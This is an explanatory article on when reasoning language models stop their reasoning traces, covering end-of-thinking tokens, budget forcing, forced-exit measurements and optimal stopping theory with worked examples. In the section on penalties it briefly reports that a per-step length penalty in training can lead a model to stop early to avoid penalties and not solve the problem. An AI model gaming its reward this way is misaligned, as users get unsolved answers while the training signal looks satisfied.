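# When reasoning models stop thinking: learned stopping decisions and optimal stopping theory

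## How a reasoning model stops thinking and answers

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate work before it answers a question. This work runs from a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words) to tens of thousands. Each further token takes time and money, and further work can correct the answer, leave it unchanged, or make it worse. Choosing when to stop is therefore a case of optimal stopping, the branch of mathematics about when to stop gathering information and act. *ESTAR* (2026), a method for shortening this work, describes the choice this way.

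### One token among many

A language model produces text one token at a time. It uses the question and everything written so far to compute a score z(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability of token y is exp(z(y)/T) divided by the sum of the same expression over the whole vocabulary, where the temperature T sets how strongly the draw favours the top-scoring tokens. A sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats.

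The text a reasoning model writes before its final answer is its *reasoning trace*. A special token, the *end-of-thinking marker*, closes the trace and opens the answer. In Qwen3, a family of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) from Alibaba, the marker is entry 151,668 in the vocabulary, as the sample code in Qwen's *Quickstart* shows. The model gives the marker a probability at every position, as it does every other token. *Settle* (Brown, Fu and Russell, 2026) points out that the marker competes with all the other tokens in ordinary sampling. *Natural stopping* occurs when the model samples the marker, which ends the trace.

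In a trained model, the chance of producing the end-of-thinking marker depends on the text so far. It is close to zero after a half-finished multiplication and much higher after a sentence that states a result. The model therefore has an implicit and partly random *stopping rule*, a rule for whether to stop or continue that uses only the text so far. If the chance were instead fixed at 1 in 1,000 at every position, traces would average about 1,000 tokens whatever the problem.

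In *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, Liu and Wang (2025) studied QwQ-32B and several smaller and larger models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. They found that the end-of-thinking marker often ranks among the ten likeliest tokens after a sentence ends, but that the models tend to prefer words such as "wait" or "but". Sampling settings also matter. For Qwen3, Alibaba recommends a temperature of 0.6 and sampling only from the 20 likeliest tokens, narrowed further to the smallest set that holds 95% of the probability. A marker in tenth place with a tiny probability falls outside that set, so it cannot be chosen.

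### Where the rule comes from

Most reasoning models learn when to stop thinking first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this two-stage training as the dominant recipe.

In the imitation stage, developers collect worked traces and adjust the model until it assigns high probability to each token in them. Every trace ends with the end-of-thinking marker, so the model learns to produce the marker there and nowhere else. Brown and colleagues make this explicit by splitting the training loss at each ordinary token into two terms, one that lowers the marker's probability and one that raises the probability of the token that comes next. Training on a 4,000-token trace therefore slightly lowers the marker's probability at about 4,000 positions and raises it at only one.

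A model trained on reasoning traces learns to stop where their writer stopped, which may not be a good place. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model, s1-32B, on only 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. Their grader judged just 53.6% of the final answers correct, but they kept the rest because they wanted to capture the process of reasoning. The model therefore learned to stop where Gemini stopped, even when Gemini's answer was wrong. Alibaba filtered traces more strictly for its larger Qwen3 models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), it took traces from an earlier reasoning model and removed those with wrong answers, heavy repetition or obvious guesswork.

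Reinforcement learning replaces the example trace with a score. The model attempts a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a competition question with a numerical solution, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed ones less likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way without any imitation stage, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It sampled 16 attempts at each question and used an algorithm called GRPO to compare them with one another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct answer and to format, which included placing the reasoning between the proper tags. It had no term for the length of the trace, though each attempt was capped at 32,768 tokens, later 65,536. During training, the average response grew steadily longer, while accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students,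 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The marker gets no separate grade in such a scheme, so the model learns when to stop, along with everything else, from the final score. When the model stops early, training makes stopping at similar points more likely if the answer is right and less likely if it is wrong.

Many of the models used in stopping research did not go through this process themselves. Alibaba used reinforcement learning on 3,995 checkable problems to train its largest Qwen3 models. It trained the versions from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and one of 30 billion, by distillation, in which the small model first imitates the outputs of larger ones, then writes its own responses while training moves its token probabilities towards those of a larger model. A small Qwen3 model's stopping rule is therefore largely a copy of a larger model's, and the copy can fail. The *Mellum2 Technical Report*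 (2026) describes thinking versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B that, on a noticeable share of prompts, never produced the end-of-thinking marker and reasoned until something cut them off. The report tentatively attributes this to too little reinforcement learning at the smallest sizes, but offers no firm explanation.

### Ending a trace from outside

Muennighoff and colleagues introduced *budget forcing*, a simple way for an operator to control when a model stops thinking. If a trace reaches a set number of tokens, a program appends the marker, and the model moves on to its answer. To lengthen a trace, the program replaces the marker with "Wait" whenever the model produces it. In one of their examples, s1-32B counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to finish. After the program inserted "Wait", the model rechecked the word and found three.

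Using budget forcing to lengthen s1-32B's thinking raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more correct answers out of 30. The gain leveled off after about six replacements of the end-of-thinking marker, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) uses budget forcing both to extend traces and to cut them short, so that every trace has exactly the same length.

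Alibaba's program makes the cut less abrupt by inserting a sentence before the marker, saying that time is short and the model must answer now. Qwen3 can then answer from an unfinished trace, although according to the technical report, nobody explicitly trained it to do so. A token budget is still a crude stopping rule, because it sets the same limit for a sum and an olympiad problem, regardless of what the model has written.

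### Reading answers from inside a trace

Researchers can use the same trick to measure how an answer develops as the model reasons. A *prefix* is the part of a reasoning trace written so far. In a *forced exit*, the researchers insert the end-of-thinking marker after a chosen prefix, and the model has to answer from there. They record a full trace, force an exit on a copy of a prefix, and note the answer. They then repeat this with longer prefixes, using a new copy each time so that the original trace doesn't change.

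Liu and Wang cut traces after every sentence. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, cut the traces of Qwen3.5-9B every 2,048 tokens, and each reading took about 48 extra tokens. A single recorded trace shows what the model would have answered under every smaller budget, because with the same random seed, a model with a budget of 1,000 tokens writes the same first 1,000 tokens as a model with no budget (*ThinkJev*, 2026). *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests many stopping rules on one recording by feeding each rule successive prefixes of the trace and noting where it would have stopped.

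Here is an invented example. The problem is 17 × 24 − 9 × 13, and the correct answer is 291. (A current model would hardly need a trace for this.)

| Cut after sentence | What the sentence adds to the trace | Answer on forced exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need 17 × 24 and then 9 × 13. | 300 |
| 2 | 17 × 24 is 340 + 68, which is 408. | 308 |
| 3 | 9 × 13 is 117, and 408 − 117 is 291. | **291** |
| 4 | Wait, 17 × 4 may be 58, which would make the first product 398. | 281 |
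| 5 | No, 17 × 4 is 68, so the result is 291. | **291** |
| 6 | A rough check, 400 − 120 = 280, is close enough. | **291** |

The marker follows sentence 6. The right answer first appears after sentence 3, and stopping there would have saved half the work. Stopping one sentence later would have returned a wrong answer. The answer doesn't change after sentence 5, so sentence 6 was unnecessary. Seeing this requires the whole table, but a stopping rule can use only the rows up to the point where it stops. After sentence 3, the text gives no sign that a doubt is coming or that it will prove groundless.

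Answers in real traces change back and forth in the same way. Brown and colleagues show a trace by Qwen3-4B on a pie-chart problem whose answer is 107 degrees. Forced exits give 107 after 1,235 tokens, then 106, then 107 again from token 1,573 to the end. Other traces reach the right answer but end on a wrong one. *ThinkBrake* (Song, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem about how many values an expression can take when its brackets move. The model correctly listed four values, went on to check 14 possible arrangements, and answered 14.

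Measurements based on forced exits have known flaws. Lorup found that Qwen3.5-9B is right more often when it stops naturally than when it is forced to answer at the same length, so forced exits may slightly underestimate its accuracy. *&lt;/think&gt; Doesn't Stop Reasoning* (2026) documents that a model can also keep reasoning after the inserted marker, in the space meant for the answer.

### Too much and too little

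Whether a trace is too long or too short depends on the *token price*, written λ, which is the minimum gain in expected accuracy that justifies generating one more token. Suppose that 500 more tokens would raise the chance of a right answer from 80% to 82%. If λ is one percentage point per 100 tokens, those tokens would have to add at least five points, so the model should answer now. If λ is one point per 1,000 tokens, half a point is enough, so the model should continue. *Overthinking* is continuing to reason after the expected gain from more tokens has fallen below the minimum set by λ. *Premature stopping* is answering while the expected gain from further reasoning is still above that minimum.

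Much of the literature uses "overthinking" more loosely. Song and colleagues, for instance, apply it to traces that reach a right answer and then overwrite it. This judges the decision to continue in hindsight, when it may have been a good decision that turned out badly. Similarly, stopping at sentence 3 in the table would have been a risky decision that happened to turn out well.

A trace's length is easy to measure, but it is only a modest guide to whether the answer is right. On most of the benchmarks Lorup used, Qwen3.5-9B was right less often when its traces were longer, and least often when they reached the 32,000-token limit. This is partly because hard problems tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers. Comparing traces of the same problem removes much of the effect of difficulty. In 387 such pairs where one trace was right and the other wrong, the shorter one was right 60%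 of the time.

On 1,276 hard problems, 213 traces hit the token limit. Lorup let these traces continue up to 80,000 tokens and gained a net 32 correct answers. That is about 15 percentage points for at most some 48,000 extra tokens per trace, or at least 0.3 points per 1,000 tokens. If 1,000 tokens are worth less than that gain, cutting off these very long and mostly unsuccessful traces was premature on average. Conversely, a 300-token trace can be far too long if the model's first line already settled the answer. Judging whether a trace is too long or too short therefore requires knowing how much more reasoning would have improved the result, as well as how many tokens the model used.

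Three questions follow. How close does natural stopping come to the best stopping rule the same model could use for a given penalty per token? It may not be close. In Lorup's tests, more than half of Qwen3.5-9B's thinking tokens come after the answer has stopped changing, and Brown and colleagues found that the marker's probability in the standard Qwen3-4B predicts little better than chance whether the model has reached a correct answer and will keep it. Does the training reward push the model to stop earlier or later when it depends only on correctness, and when it also penalizes length? And if a wrong answer is far worse than using any number of tokens, as it may be in medicine or engineering, how much longer should a model reason, and when should it give no answer?

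## Stopping as a choice between answering now and paying for more thought

To compare stopping rules, we must first specify what information a rule may use, how much a correct answer is worth, how much to penalize each token, and when the trace must end. We can then calculate the best rule, at least in small cases.

### The parts of the problem

The *state* is everything the decision may depend on, which here is the question plus the prefix. A language model draws its next token from this text alone, so the text contains all there is to know about how the trace may continue. Tuisov (2027), in *Search as Computation Allocation*, likewise notes that for any program that computes before it decides, the full record of its steps always works as a state, even when no shorter summary would. But with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10^500 possible prefixes of just 100 tokens,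 far too many to work out a decision for each, so researchers simplify the problem. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning*, base the decision on four numbers computed from the model's internal activity, one of which measures its uncertainty about what comes next. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, keep the text but allow a stop only at the end of a paragraph.

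The payoff of stopping starts with A, the probability that the model's answer is correct if it stops now. A wrong answer counts as zero, however much harm it might do. When the correct answer is known, A is exactly 1 or 0, and Ehab and colleagues grade each forced exit this way when they prepare their training data. A stopping rule in use has no answer key, so its A is the share of cases in which the model would answer correctly, among all cases that look the same up to this point. Both versions of A give a rule the same expected payoff, so researchers can score the rule with ones and zeros that are unavailable to the rule itself.

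The cost is the token price λ times L, the number of tokens in the prefix. Stopping therefore earns

A − λL

Ehab and colleagues trained stopping rules for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with λ set to zero and to values from 10⁻⁶ (0.1 percentage points of accuracy per 1,000 tokens) to 10⁻⁴ (10 percentage points).

The *horizon* is the last point at which the model can still be thinking. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) studies models that rewrite a program in response to test results, and sets the horizon at ten rounds. The reward at the horizon depends on how the process ends. If an operator forces an exit there, the model still receives A. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025), a program grades the text as it stands at the limit, so a trace that has not yet stated an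 answer receives nothing.

A penalty of λ per token limits thinking even without a horizon. More thought can raise the chance of a right answer from A by at most 1 − A, so a rule with an expected total penalty above that would do worse than answering at once. The expected number of further tokens under the best rule is therefore at most (1 − A)/λ. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a bound for computation in general that includes this one as a special case. When A = 0.90 and λ = 10⁻⁵, the bound is 10,000 tokens on average, though a single trace may run longer.

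Finally, a stopping rule can't depend on future information. Stopping just before the model switches from the right answer to a wrong one would be an excellent outcome, but nobody can follow that as a rule because it requires knowing what the model would do next.

### The Bellman equation

Let V be the highest expected payoff available from a given prefix, counting only the tokens still to come. The reasoner has two options. It can answer now and earn A. Or it can write another step, pay for it, and then face the same choice with a longer prefix. V is the better of the two:

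V(prefix) = max{ A(prefix), E[ V(next prefix) − λ × added tokens ] }

E is the average over the next steps the model might write, weighted by their probability. The second term is the *continuation value*. Ehab and colleagues use this equation for reasoning traces. It is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a decision now in terms of the value of the best later decisions. The optimal stopping rule is to answer at the first prefix where A is at least as large as the continuation value.

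The payoff formula subtracts a penalty for every token in the trace, while the Bellman equation subtracts one only for added tokens. Suppose a model has written 8,000 tokens at λ = 10⁻⁵, for a penalty of 0.08. If it answers now, its payoff is A − 0.08. If it writes 500 more tokens, its expected payoff is the average of V at the next prefix, minus 0.005 for the new tokens and the same 0.08. Because the 0.08 is subtracted from both payoffs, it doesn't affect which is larger. The model should therefore not continue or stop merely because it has already written many tokens. The length of the trace can still matter as evidence. If 8,000 tokens have produced nothing, the problem is probably hard for this model, which lowers both A and the expected value of continuing.

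### A worked example

Suppose a model has a 0.40 chance of being right if it answers at once, and it can take up to two reasoning steps before answering. The first step has a 0.4 chance of leading to a state called "found", where the model has a promising line of argument and a 0.90 chance of being right. It has a 0.6 chance of leading to "lost", where the model's chance of being right is 0.30. From "lost", a second step has a 0.2 chance of raising the model's chance of being right to 0.90 and otherwise leaves it at 0.30. From "found", a second step raises the model's chance of being right to 0.92.

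*Backward induction* solves this problem by starting at the horizon and working back. After two steps the model must answer, so it has no decision to make. One step earlier, the value of each state depends only on numbers already known. If the model takes a second step from "lost", its average chance of a right answer is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.42. From "found", the chance is 0.92.

With a penalty of 0.05 per step, continuing from "lost" is worth 0.42 − 0.05 = 0.37, more than the 0.30 for answering, so the model should continue. Continuing from "found" is worth 0.87, less than the 0.90 for answering, so it should answer. The two states are therefore worth 0.37 and 0.90, which makes the first step worth 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.37 − 0.05 = 0.532, compared with 0.40 for answering at once. The best plan is to think for one step, answer if it succeeds, and think again if it fails.

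With a penalty of 0.15 per step, a second step is no longer worth taking in either state. Taking one step and then answering has an expected value of 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.6 × 0.30 − 0.15 = 0.39. Answering immediately has an expected value of 0.40, so the model should do that.

| State | Value of answering now | Value of going on at 0.05 per step | Value of going on at 0.15 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | **0.90** | 0.87 | 0.77 |
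| Lost | 0.30 at 0.05; **0.30** at 0.15 | **0.37** | 0.27 |
| Start | 0.40 at 0.05; **0.40** at 0.15 | **0.532** | 0.39 |

When the penalty per step is between 0.12 and 0.14, the model should take one step and then answer whatever happens. At 0.13, it should keep thinking at the start, where its chance of being right is 0.40, but answer when lost, even though the chance is then only 0.30. Being unsure is not enough reason to continue; the next step must also be expected to improve the chance of being right by more than the penalty. Below 0.02 per step, even the small gain from continuing after "found" exceeds the penalty, so the model should always take both steps.

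The best plan beats any fixed number of steps because it reacts to the result of the first. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, it scores 0.532, while always taking one step scores 0.49 and always taking two scores 0.52. Suppose instead that the model had advance information about how its reasoning would go, and that an immediate answer were right with probability 0.40 in every case. It would think once when that leads to "found", twice when only the second step succeeds, and answer at once otherwise. This would score 0.4 × 0.85 + 0.12 × 0.80 + 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.628. That is 0.096 more than the best plan, but no rule can gain this difference without foresight.

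### The Snell envelope

The *Snell envelope*, named after the mathematician J. Laurie Snell, gives another way to describe the same solution. Suppose someone could buy the model's position partway through a trace, with the right to decide when the model stops thinking and answers. The Snell envelope is the fair price of that position at each point, minus the cost of all tokens used so far.

The Snell envelope is the best expected net payoff still available at each step. It is never below the net payoff of answering now, because the model can always do that. It also never rises on average from one step to the next, because it already includes the best that waiting can bring. The envelope is the lowest set of values with both properties. *Optimal Depth of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that its value at the start is the value of the whole problem, and that the best rule stops when the immediate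 reward is at least the value of continuing. At that point, the envelope equals the payoff of answering.

In the example where each step deducts 0.05, the envelope starts at 0.532. After one step it is 0.85 in "found" (0.90 minus 0.05 for the step) and 0.32 in "lost". Weighted by 0.4 and 0.6, these average to 0.532, so the model loses nothing on average by thinking when thinking is worthwhile. But if it keeps thinking after reaching "found", the envelope drops to 0.82, and no later decision can recover the lost 0.03.

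This splits regret, the payoff lost compared with the best rule, into two parts. Overthinking is measured by expected falls in the envelope, and premature stopping by the gap between the envelope and the payoff at the moment of answering. A model that always takes two steps loses 0.03 in the 40% of cases where it had already found the answer, or 0.012 on average, which is the difference between 0.532 and 0.52. A model that always takes one step never overthinks, but in 60% of cases it answers from "lost" and gives up 0.07, or 0.042 on average, which is the difference between 0.532 and 0.49. The same stopping rule can overthink some questions and stop too early on others.

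### Older roots: sampling and the value of computation

The statistical theory of stopping began in the 1940s, when Abraham Wald analysed tests for inspecting goods. In these tests, an inspector draws items from a batch one at a time and after each one accepts the batch, rejects it or draws again. Snell introduced what is now called the Snell envelope in 1952, and Yuan-Shih Chow, Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund set out the general theory in their 1971 book *Great Expectations*.

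Hay and colleagues give a small problem in Wald's style, in which an action has a success rate of either one in three or two in three, with both equally likely beforehand. Each simulation of the action subtracts a small amount from the final reward. After s successes and f failures, the odds in favour of the better rate are 2 to the power s − f, so the difference s − f summarizes the whole record. If the amount subtracted is small enough, the best plan is to keep simulating while s − f is −1, 0 or 1. Nobody has found a number that summarizes a reasoning trace so completely.

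Thinking has value because it can change a decision, even though it yields no new facts about the world, unlike the inspections that Wald's inspector pays for. According to Hay and colleagues, James Matheson worked this out in 1968 from Ronald Howard's theory of the value of information, and I. J. Good independently proposed it for chess programs. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989), by Eric Horvitz, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman, developed an expected value of computation and applied it in a high-stakes medical domain. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea its standard form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Metareasoning is reasoning about how to reason.

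*The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001) explains Russell and Wefald's theory with the example of a company head who plans to close some factories and could first run a simulation. The simulation is worth running if it is likely to improve the decision by more than the harm done by the delay. In general, the net value of a computation is its expected benefit to the final action minus the loss from the time it takes. An ideal reasoner keeps performing the computation with the highest expected net value until none has a positive value, then acts.

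When a reasoning model can only continue or answer, the next step is the only computation to value. The net value of that step is the continuation value minus A. In the worked example, at 0.05 per step, this is 0.132 at the start, 0.07 when lost and −0.03 when found.

Working out the value of all possible later steps is usually too hard, so Russell and Wefald also used a shortcut that treats the next computation as the last. Hay and colleagues proved that whenever this one-step calculation favours continuing, continuing is best. But it can favour stopping when continuing would be better. Suppose the first step of an argument only sets up the second, so the chance of a right answer stays at 0.40 after one step and rises to 0.90 after two. If we subtract 0.05 for each step, taking both gives a net gain of 0.40, but the one-step calculation gives a loss of 0.05 and so favours stopping.

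Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, measured how much this shortcut loses in a simulated yes-or-no prediction task. Each unit of thought gave noisy evidence, and the reasoner could use up to 29 units. A right prediction earned +1 and a wrong one −1. They calculated the best policy exactly by backward induction. A policy that weighed the one-step value together with the value of knowing everything came within 5.2% of the best at every penalty on thinking they tried. It beat the one-step shortcut by 7% to 36% wherever the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence. The shortcut works well when each step adds less than the one before, but much less well when insight comes in occasional large jumps.

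*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata et al., 2024) applies the value of computation to language models. Its training reward, as given in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025), is the increase in the log probability of the correct answer, minus a penalty proportional to the number of tokens. This differs from A − λL because of the logarithm. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the reward as raising it from 0.45 to 0.90, although the first change adds one correct answer per hundred questions and the second adds forty-five. The reward therefore gives a model an incentive to use many tokens on questions it will almost certainly get wrong anyway.

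### A price, a discount or a limit

A fixed penalty per token suits a user who pays by the token, but the Bellman equation can also handle a penalty that varies with position. This may suit a provider better, since Ayoub and colleagues note that a model's computing and memory needs grow as the text gets longer, which may make the 20,000th token more expensive than the 200th. A linear penalty also grows without limit, so at λ = 10⁻⁴ a right answer after 12,000 tokens earns −0.2, less than an immediate wrong answer. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that a per-step penalty in training can lead a model to stop early to avoid further penalties instead of solving the problem.

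A *discount* multiplies the payoff by a factor γ slightly below 1 for every token, so stopping earns γ^L × A. This suits answers that become less useful with time. Past tokens don't affect the choice here either, because they multiply the value of both options by the same amount. The payoff never becomes negative, but solving a problem that needs many tokens can earn almost nothing. With γ = 0.9999, a right answer keeps about 90% of its value after 1,000 tokens, 37% after 10,000 and less than 1% after 50,000. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests letting the user choose the strength of the discount, by pairing strong discounts in training with prompts such as "Work as quickly as possible" and weak ones with prompts that allow plenty of time.

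Ayoub and colleagues treat a discount as interpretable as a small token cost, and the two do behave alike on successful traces when γ is close to 1. If p is the share of right answers and L the average length of the successful attempts, they show that the expected discounted payoff is approximately

p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1))

Failed attempts don't affect L. A wrong answer earns zero whether it comes after 100 tokens or 100,000, so a discount doesn't penalise long failures. A per-token penalty does, so it favours answering at once when the model can't solve the question.

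The same difference appears in the worked example if each step multiplies the payoff by γ. Any discount mild enough to make the first step worthwhile (γ above about 0.73) also makes a second step worthwhile from "lost", because discounting takes little from a small expected payoff. Thinking once and then answering whatever the result is therefore never the best plan under discounting, although it is best when each step instead subtracts 0.13 from the payoff.

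A discount that is too strong sacrifices accuracy. Ayoub and colleagues compare a policy that always succeeds but takes three or four steps with one that takes two steps but succeeds only with chance p. If p is 0.8 and three and four steps are equally likely, the quick policy scores higher whenever γ is below about 0.86. They prove that, for a finite set of policies, when γ is above a threshold below 1 that depends on the problem, the policies ranked best are those with the highest accuracy and, among those, the shortest successful traces.

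A *hard limit* allows a fixed number of tokens without penalty and forbids any more. The number of tokens already used then matters because it determines how many remain, so Tuisov adds the remaining budget to the state. The only reason to stop early is that more thinking would make the answer worse. With a limit of two steps and no penalty per step, the model in the example should always take both, which makes it right 62% of the time. It should take the second step even from "found", because doing so raises its chance of being right by two percentage points.

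A limit on the total for many questions works differently, because tokens saved on one question can go to another. The best way to divide them is to charge the same price on every question, set at the level that uses up the total. An operator with a fixed computing budget and a stream of questions therefore has an implicit token price. In the example, a price of 0.05 leads to an average of 1.6 steps per question and 61.2% right answers. Giving a random 60% of questions two steps and the rest one uses the same average number of steps but gets 58.8% right.

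### Where the fit is loose

In the classical theory, the stopping rule does not affect the process being observed. A reasoning model, however, uses the same parameters to write its trace and to end it. The theory therefore applies cleanly to a frozen model with a separate program that decides when to force an exit, but less cleanly to training that changes when the model stops by itself. Ehab and colleagues point out that training a model to produce shorter traces mixes learning to write concisely, search differently, avoid dead ends and decide when to end. Such training can make traces much shorter without improving the model's decisions about when to stop. "Optimal" here always means optimal for a fixed model, because training changes both the process and the best stopping rule for it.

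The second difficulty is that the chance of being right is unknown in practice. In the worked example, "found" means a 0.90 chance, but a real rule has only indirect evidence. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) describes this evidence as a running answer plus a signal, such as the model's confidence or how long the answer has stayed the same. The rule also needs an estimate of how much the next step is likely to help, which is even harder to get. An operator could estimate this by letting the model continue many times from the same prefix, but that would use far more tokens than good stopping could save. In practice, researchers estimate both quantities from earlier traces on other questions, and errors in those estimates make the model stop too early or too late.

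The third is that a model can lose a right answer it already had. Tuisov proves that one more computation can never make the expected result worse before costs, provided the reasoner can ignore what it has learned and keep its old decision. Hammar and colleagues build this safeguard into their system, which tests every version of a program and keeps the one that scores best. Another round can therefore waste money but cannot make the result worse. Most mathematical questions have no such test, and a model that bases its answer on its full trace also relies on its later mistakes. The drop from 0.40 to 0.30 in "lost" is harmless by comparison, because it reflects what the reasoner has learned about the odds and the average over both outcomes still rises to 0.54, whereas with a real model the average itself can fall.

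Results from Ehab and colleagues suggest that, late in a trace, such losses roughly cancel the gains on problems of moderate difficulty. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 77.4% with traces averaging 3,377 tokens. When their program stopped it early, it scored 78.1% with 1,325 tokens. The 0.7-point difference is weak evidence that the extra thinking did harm. The researchers made the model state its answer immediately after the trace, and its full-trace score was higher when they let it keep working in the answer section, because some traces ended before reaching a result. Stopping early lowered the score by 0.7 points on easier school problems and by 0.9 points on the harder AIME.

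The Bellman equation remains correct when answers can get worse, since it doesn't require A to rise. But stopping can then be optimal even if tokens cost nothing. For example, if a second step from "found" lowered the chance from 0.90 to 0.86, the model should answer at "found" instead of taking that step.

### Why the secretary problem misleads

The best-known stopping problem is the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of applicants in random order, must accept or reject each one on the spot, and wants to hire the best. The solution is to reject roughly the first 37% and then take the first applicant who is better than all of those.

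Almost every assumption behind that rule is wrong for a reasoning trace. There is no penalty for interviewing more applicants, so the employer's only reason to stop is the risk of losing a good candidate. Applicants arrive in random order, so earlier ones don't help predict later ones, while each step of a trace builds on the steps before it. A rejected applicant can't be hired later, but a model that continues past an answer usually still has that answer. The employer also knows how many applicants there are and counts hiring the second-best as a complete failure. The 37% rule therefore doesn't justify having a model ignore the first third of its reasoning.

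Selling a house is a better comparison, if the owner pays for advertising each day and earns the accepted offer minus those payments. Wald's inspector is even closer, because each item costs something to examine and the inspector uses what they learn from it to reach a verdict.

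## When a confidence threshold is the best rule and when it fails

Most practical methods for ending a trace early compute a confidence score as the model reasons and stop it once the score passes a fixed level, such as 0.9. The optimal rule instead compares A, the chance that an answer given now would be correct, with the continuation value. Using a fixed threshold on A is optimal if A alone determines which choice is better, and if that choice switches only once, from continuing to answering, as A rises.

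The earlier worked example breaks this condition. At a penalty of 0.13 per step, the best plan is to continue from the start, where A is 0.40, and to answer from "lost", where A is 0.30. No threshold can do both. Under the best threshold, the model keeps thinking in both states and earns 0.404, compared with 0.410 under the best plan. The loss is small here but can be much larger in other cases.

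### Wald's test

A confidence threshold is the best rule in the setting that Wald studied. An observer has to choose between two hypotheses. The observations are independent, follow the same distribution and cost the same amount each. After each one, the observer updates the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the whole record under hypothesis 1 divided by its probability under hypothesis 0. In Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, the observer continues while this ratio lies between two boundaries, accepts hypothesis 1 at the upper one and accepts hypothesis 0 at the lower one. If α is the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing hypothesis 1, and β the acceptable chance of wrongly choosing hypothesis 0, the boundaries are approximately

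upper = (1 − β)/α and lower = β/(1 − α)

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. If the hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, a likelihood ratio of 19 means hypothesis 1 is 95% likely, and a ratio of 1/19 means the same for hypothesis 0. The observer therefore stops once it is 95% sure of either hypothesis.

In the earlier example, the action's success rate is either one in three or two in three. Each success doubles the ratio and each failure halves it. Four more successes than failures give a ratio of 16, which is too low, and five more give 32. The test therefore ends when successes outnumber failures by five, or the reverse. This takes about 14 observations on average, and the result is wrong one time in 33. A test that fixes the number of observations in advance needs about 30 to be as reliable.

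Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that this test needs the fewest observations on average among all tests with error rates at least as low, whichever hypothesis is true. Fixed boundaries on the likelihood ratio are enough because the value of continuing depends only on current confidence. Two observers with the same ratio have the same prospects, even if one has made five observations and the other fifty.

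### Whole answers fit the test better than one trace

A single trace violates these assumptions. Each step builds on earlier ones, so ten sentences supporting an answer may all rest on the same early mistake. Steps also differ in length, and most questions have more than two possible answers.

Repeated sampling of whole answers is a better fit. In *self-consistency*, a model answers the same question many times from scratch, and a program returns the most common answer. For a given question, the samples are independent, follow the same distribution and take the same amount of compute on average. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) uses Wald's test to decide when to stop sampling. It considers only the two most frequent answers and tests whether the leader is really more common than the runner-up.

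They compared this with a vote over 40 samples, using OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 AIME. At medium reasoning effort both methods scored 90.0%, and the test used 84.8% fewer tokens. At low effort the test scored 80.0% and the vote 70.0%, a difference of three problems out of 30, and the test used 63.9% fewer tokens. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to allowing more than 40 samples on the hardest questions. On one of these, a variant of the test took 63 samples, in which the correct answer came up nine times and three wrong answers came up six times each.

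However, their settings are far from Wald's. They set β to about 0.95 and tested an even split between the two answers against a split of 50.01% to 49.99%. This puts the upper boundary at about 1.0005 instead of 19. In effect, the program stops once the leading answer is three samples ahead. Two equally common answers would soon produce such a lead by chance, so the nominal 5% error rate offers little protection. The savings are good evidence for flexible voting, but not for Wald's guarantee. *Adaptive Self-Consistency* (2026) describes newer tests that certify an answer as the most common one, with error rates that hold however often the program checks. Even a perfect test of this kind can identify only the most common answer, which may be wrong.

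### Looking one step ahead

A threshold can also be optimal without Wald's two hypotheses. Suppose a homeowner receives offers that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, pays 2 in advertising for each further offer, and can still accept earlier ones. If the best offer so far is y, one more offer raises it by (100 − y)²/200 on average. This average gain equals the advertising cost when y is 80, so the owner should sell once the best offer reaches 80.

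This is an example of the *one-step look-ahead rule*, which is to stop as soon as stopping now is at least as good as taking exactly one more step and then stopping. Russell and Wefald used the same shortcut for computation. A reasoning model following this rule would answer when the next step's expected increase in A is no more than λ times the number of tokens in that step.

The rule is optimal in the *monotone case*, where once its condition for stopping is met, it stays met at every later point. Any plan to continue is a series of single steps, so if each step loses on average, the whole plan does too. The house sale is monotone because the best offer so far never falls. *The Monotone Case Approach for the Solution of Certain Multidimensional Optimal Stopping* (2017) traces the idea to Chow and Robbins in 1961.

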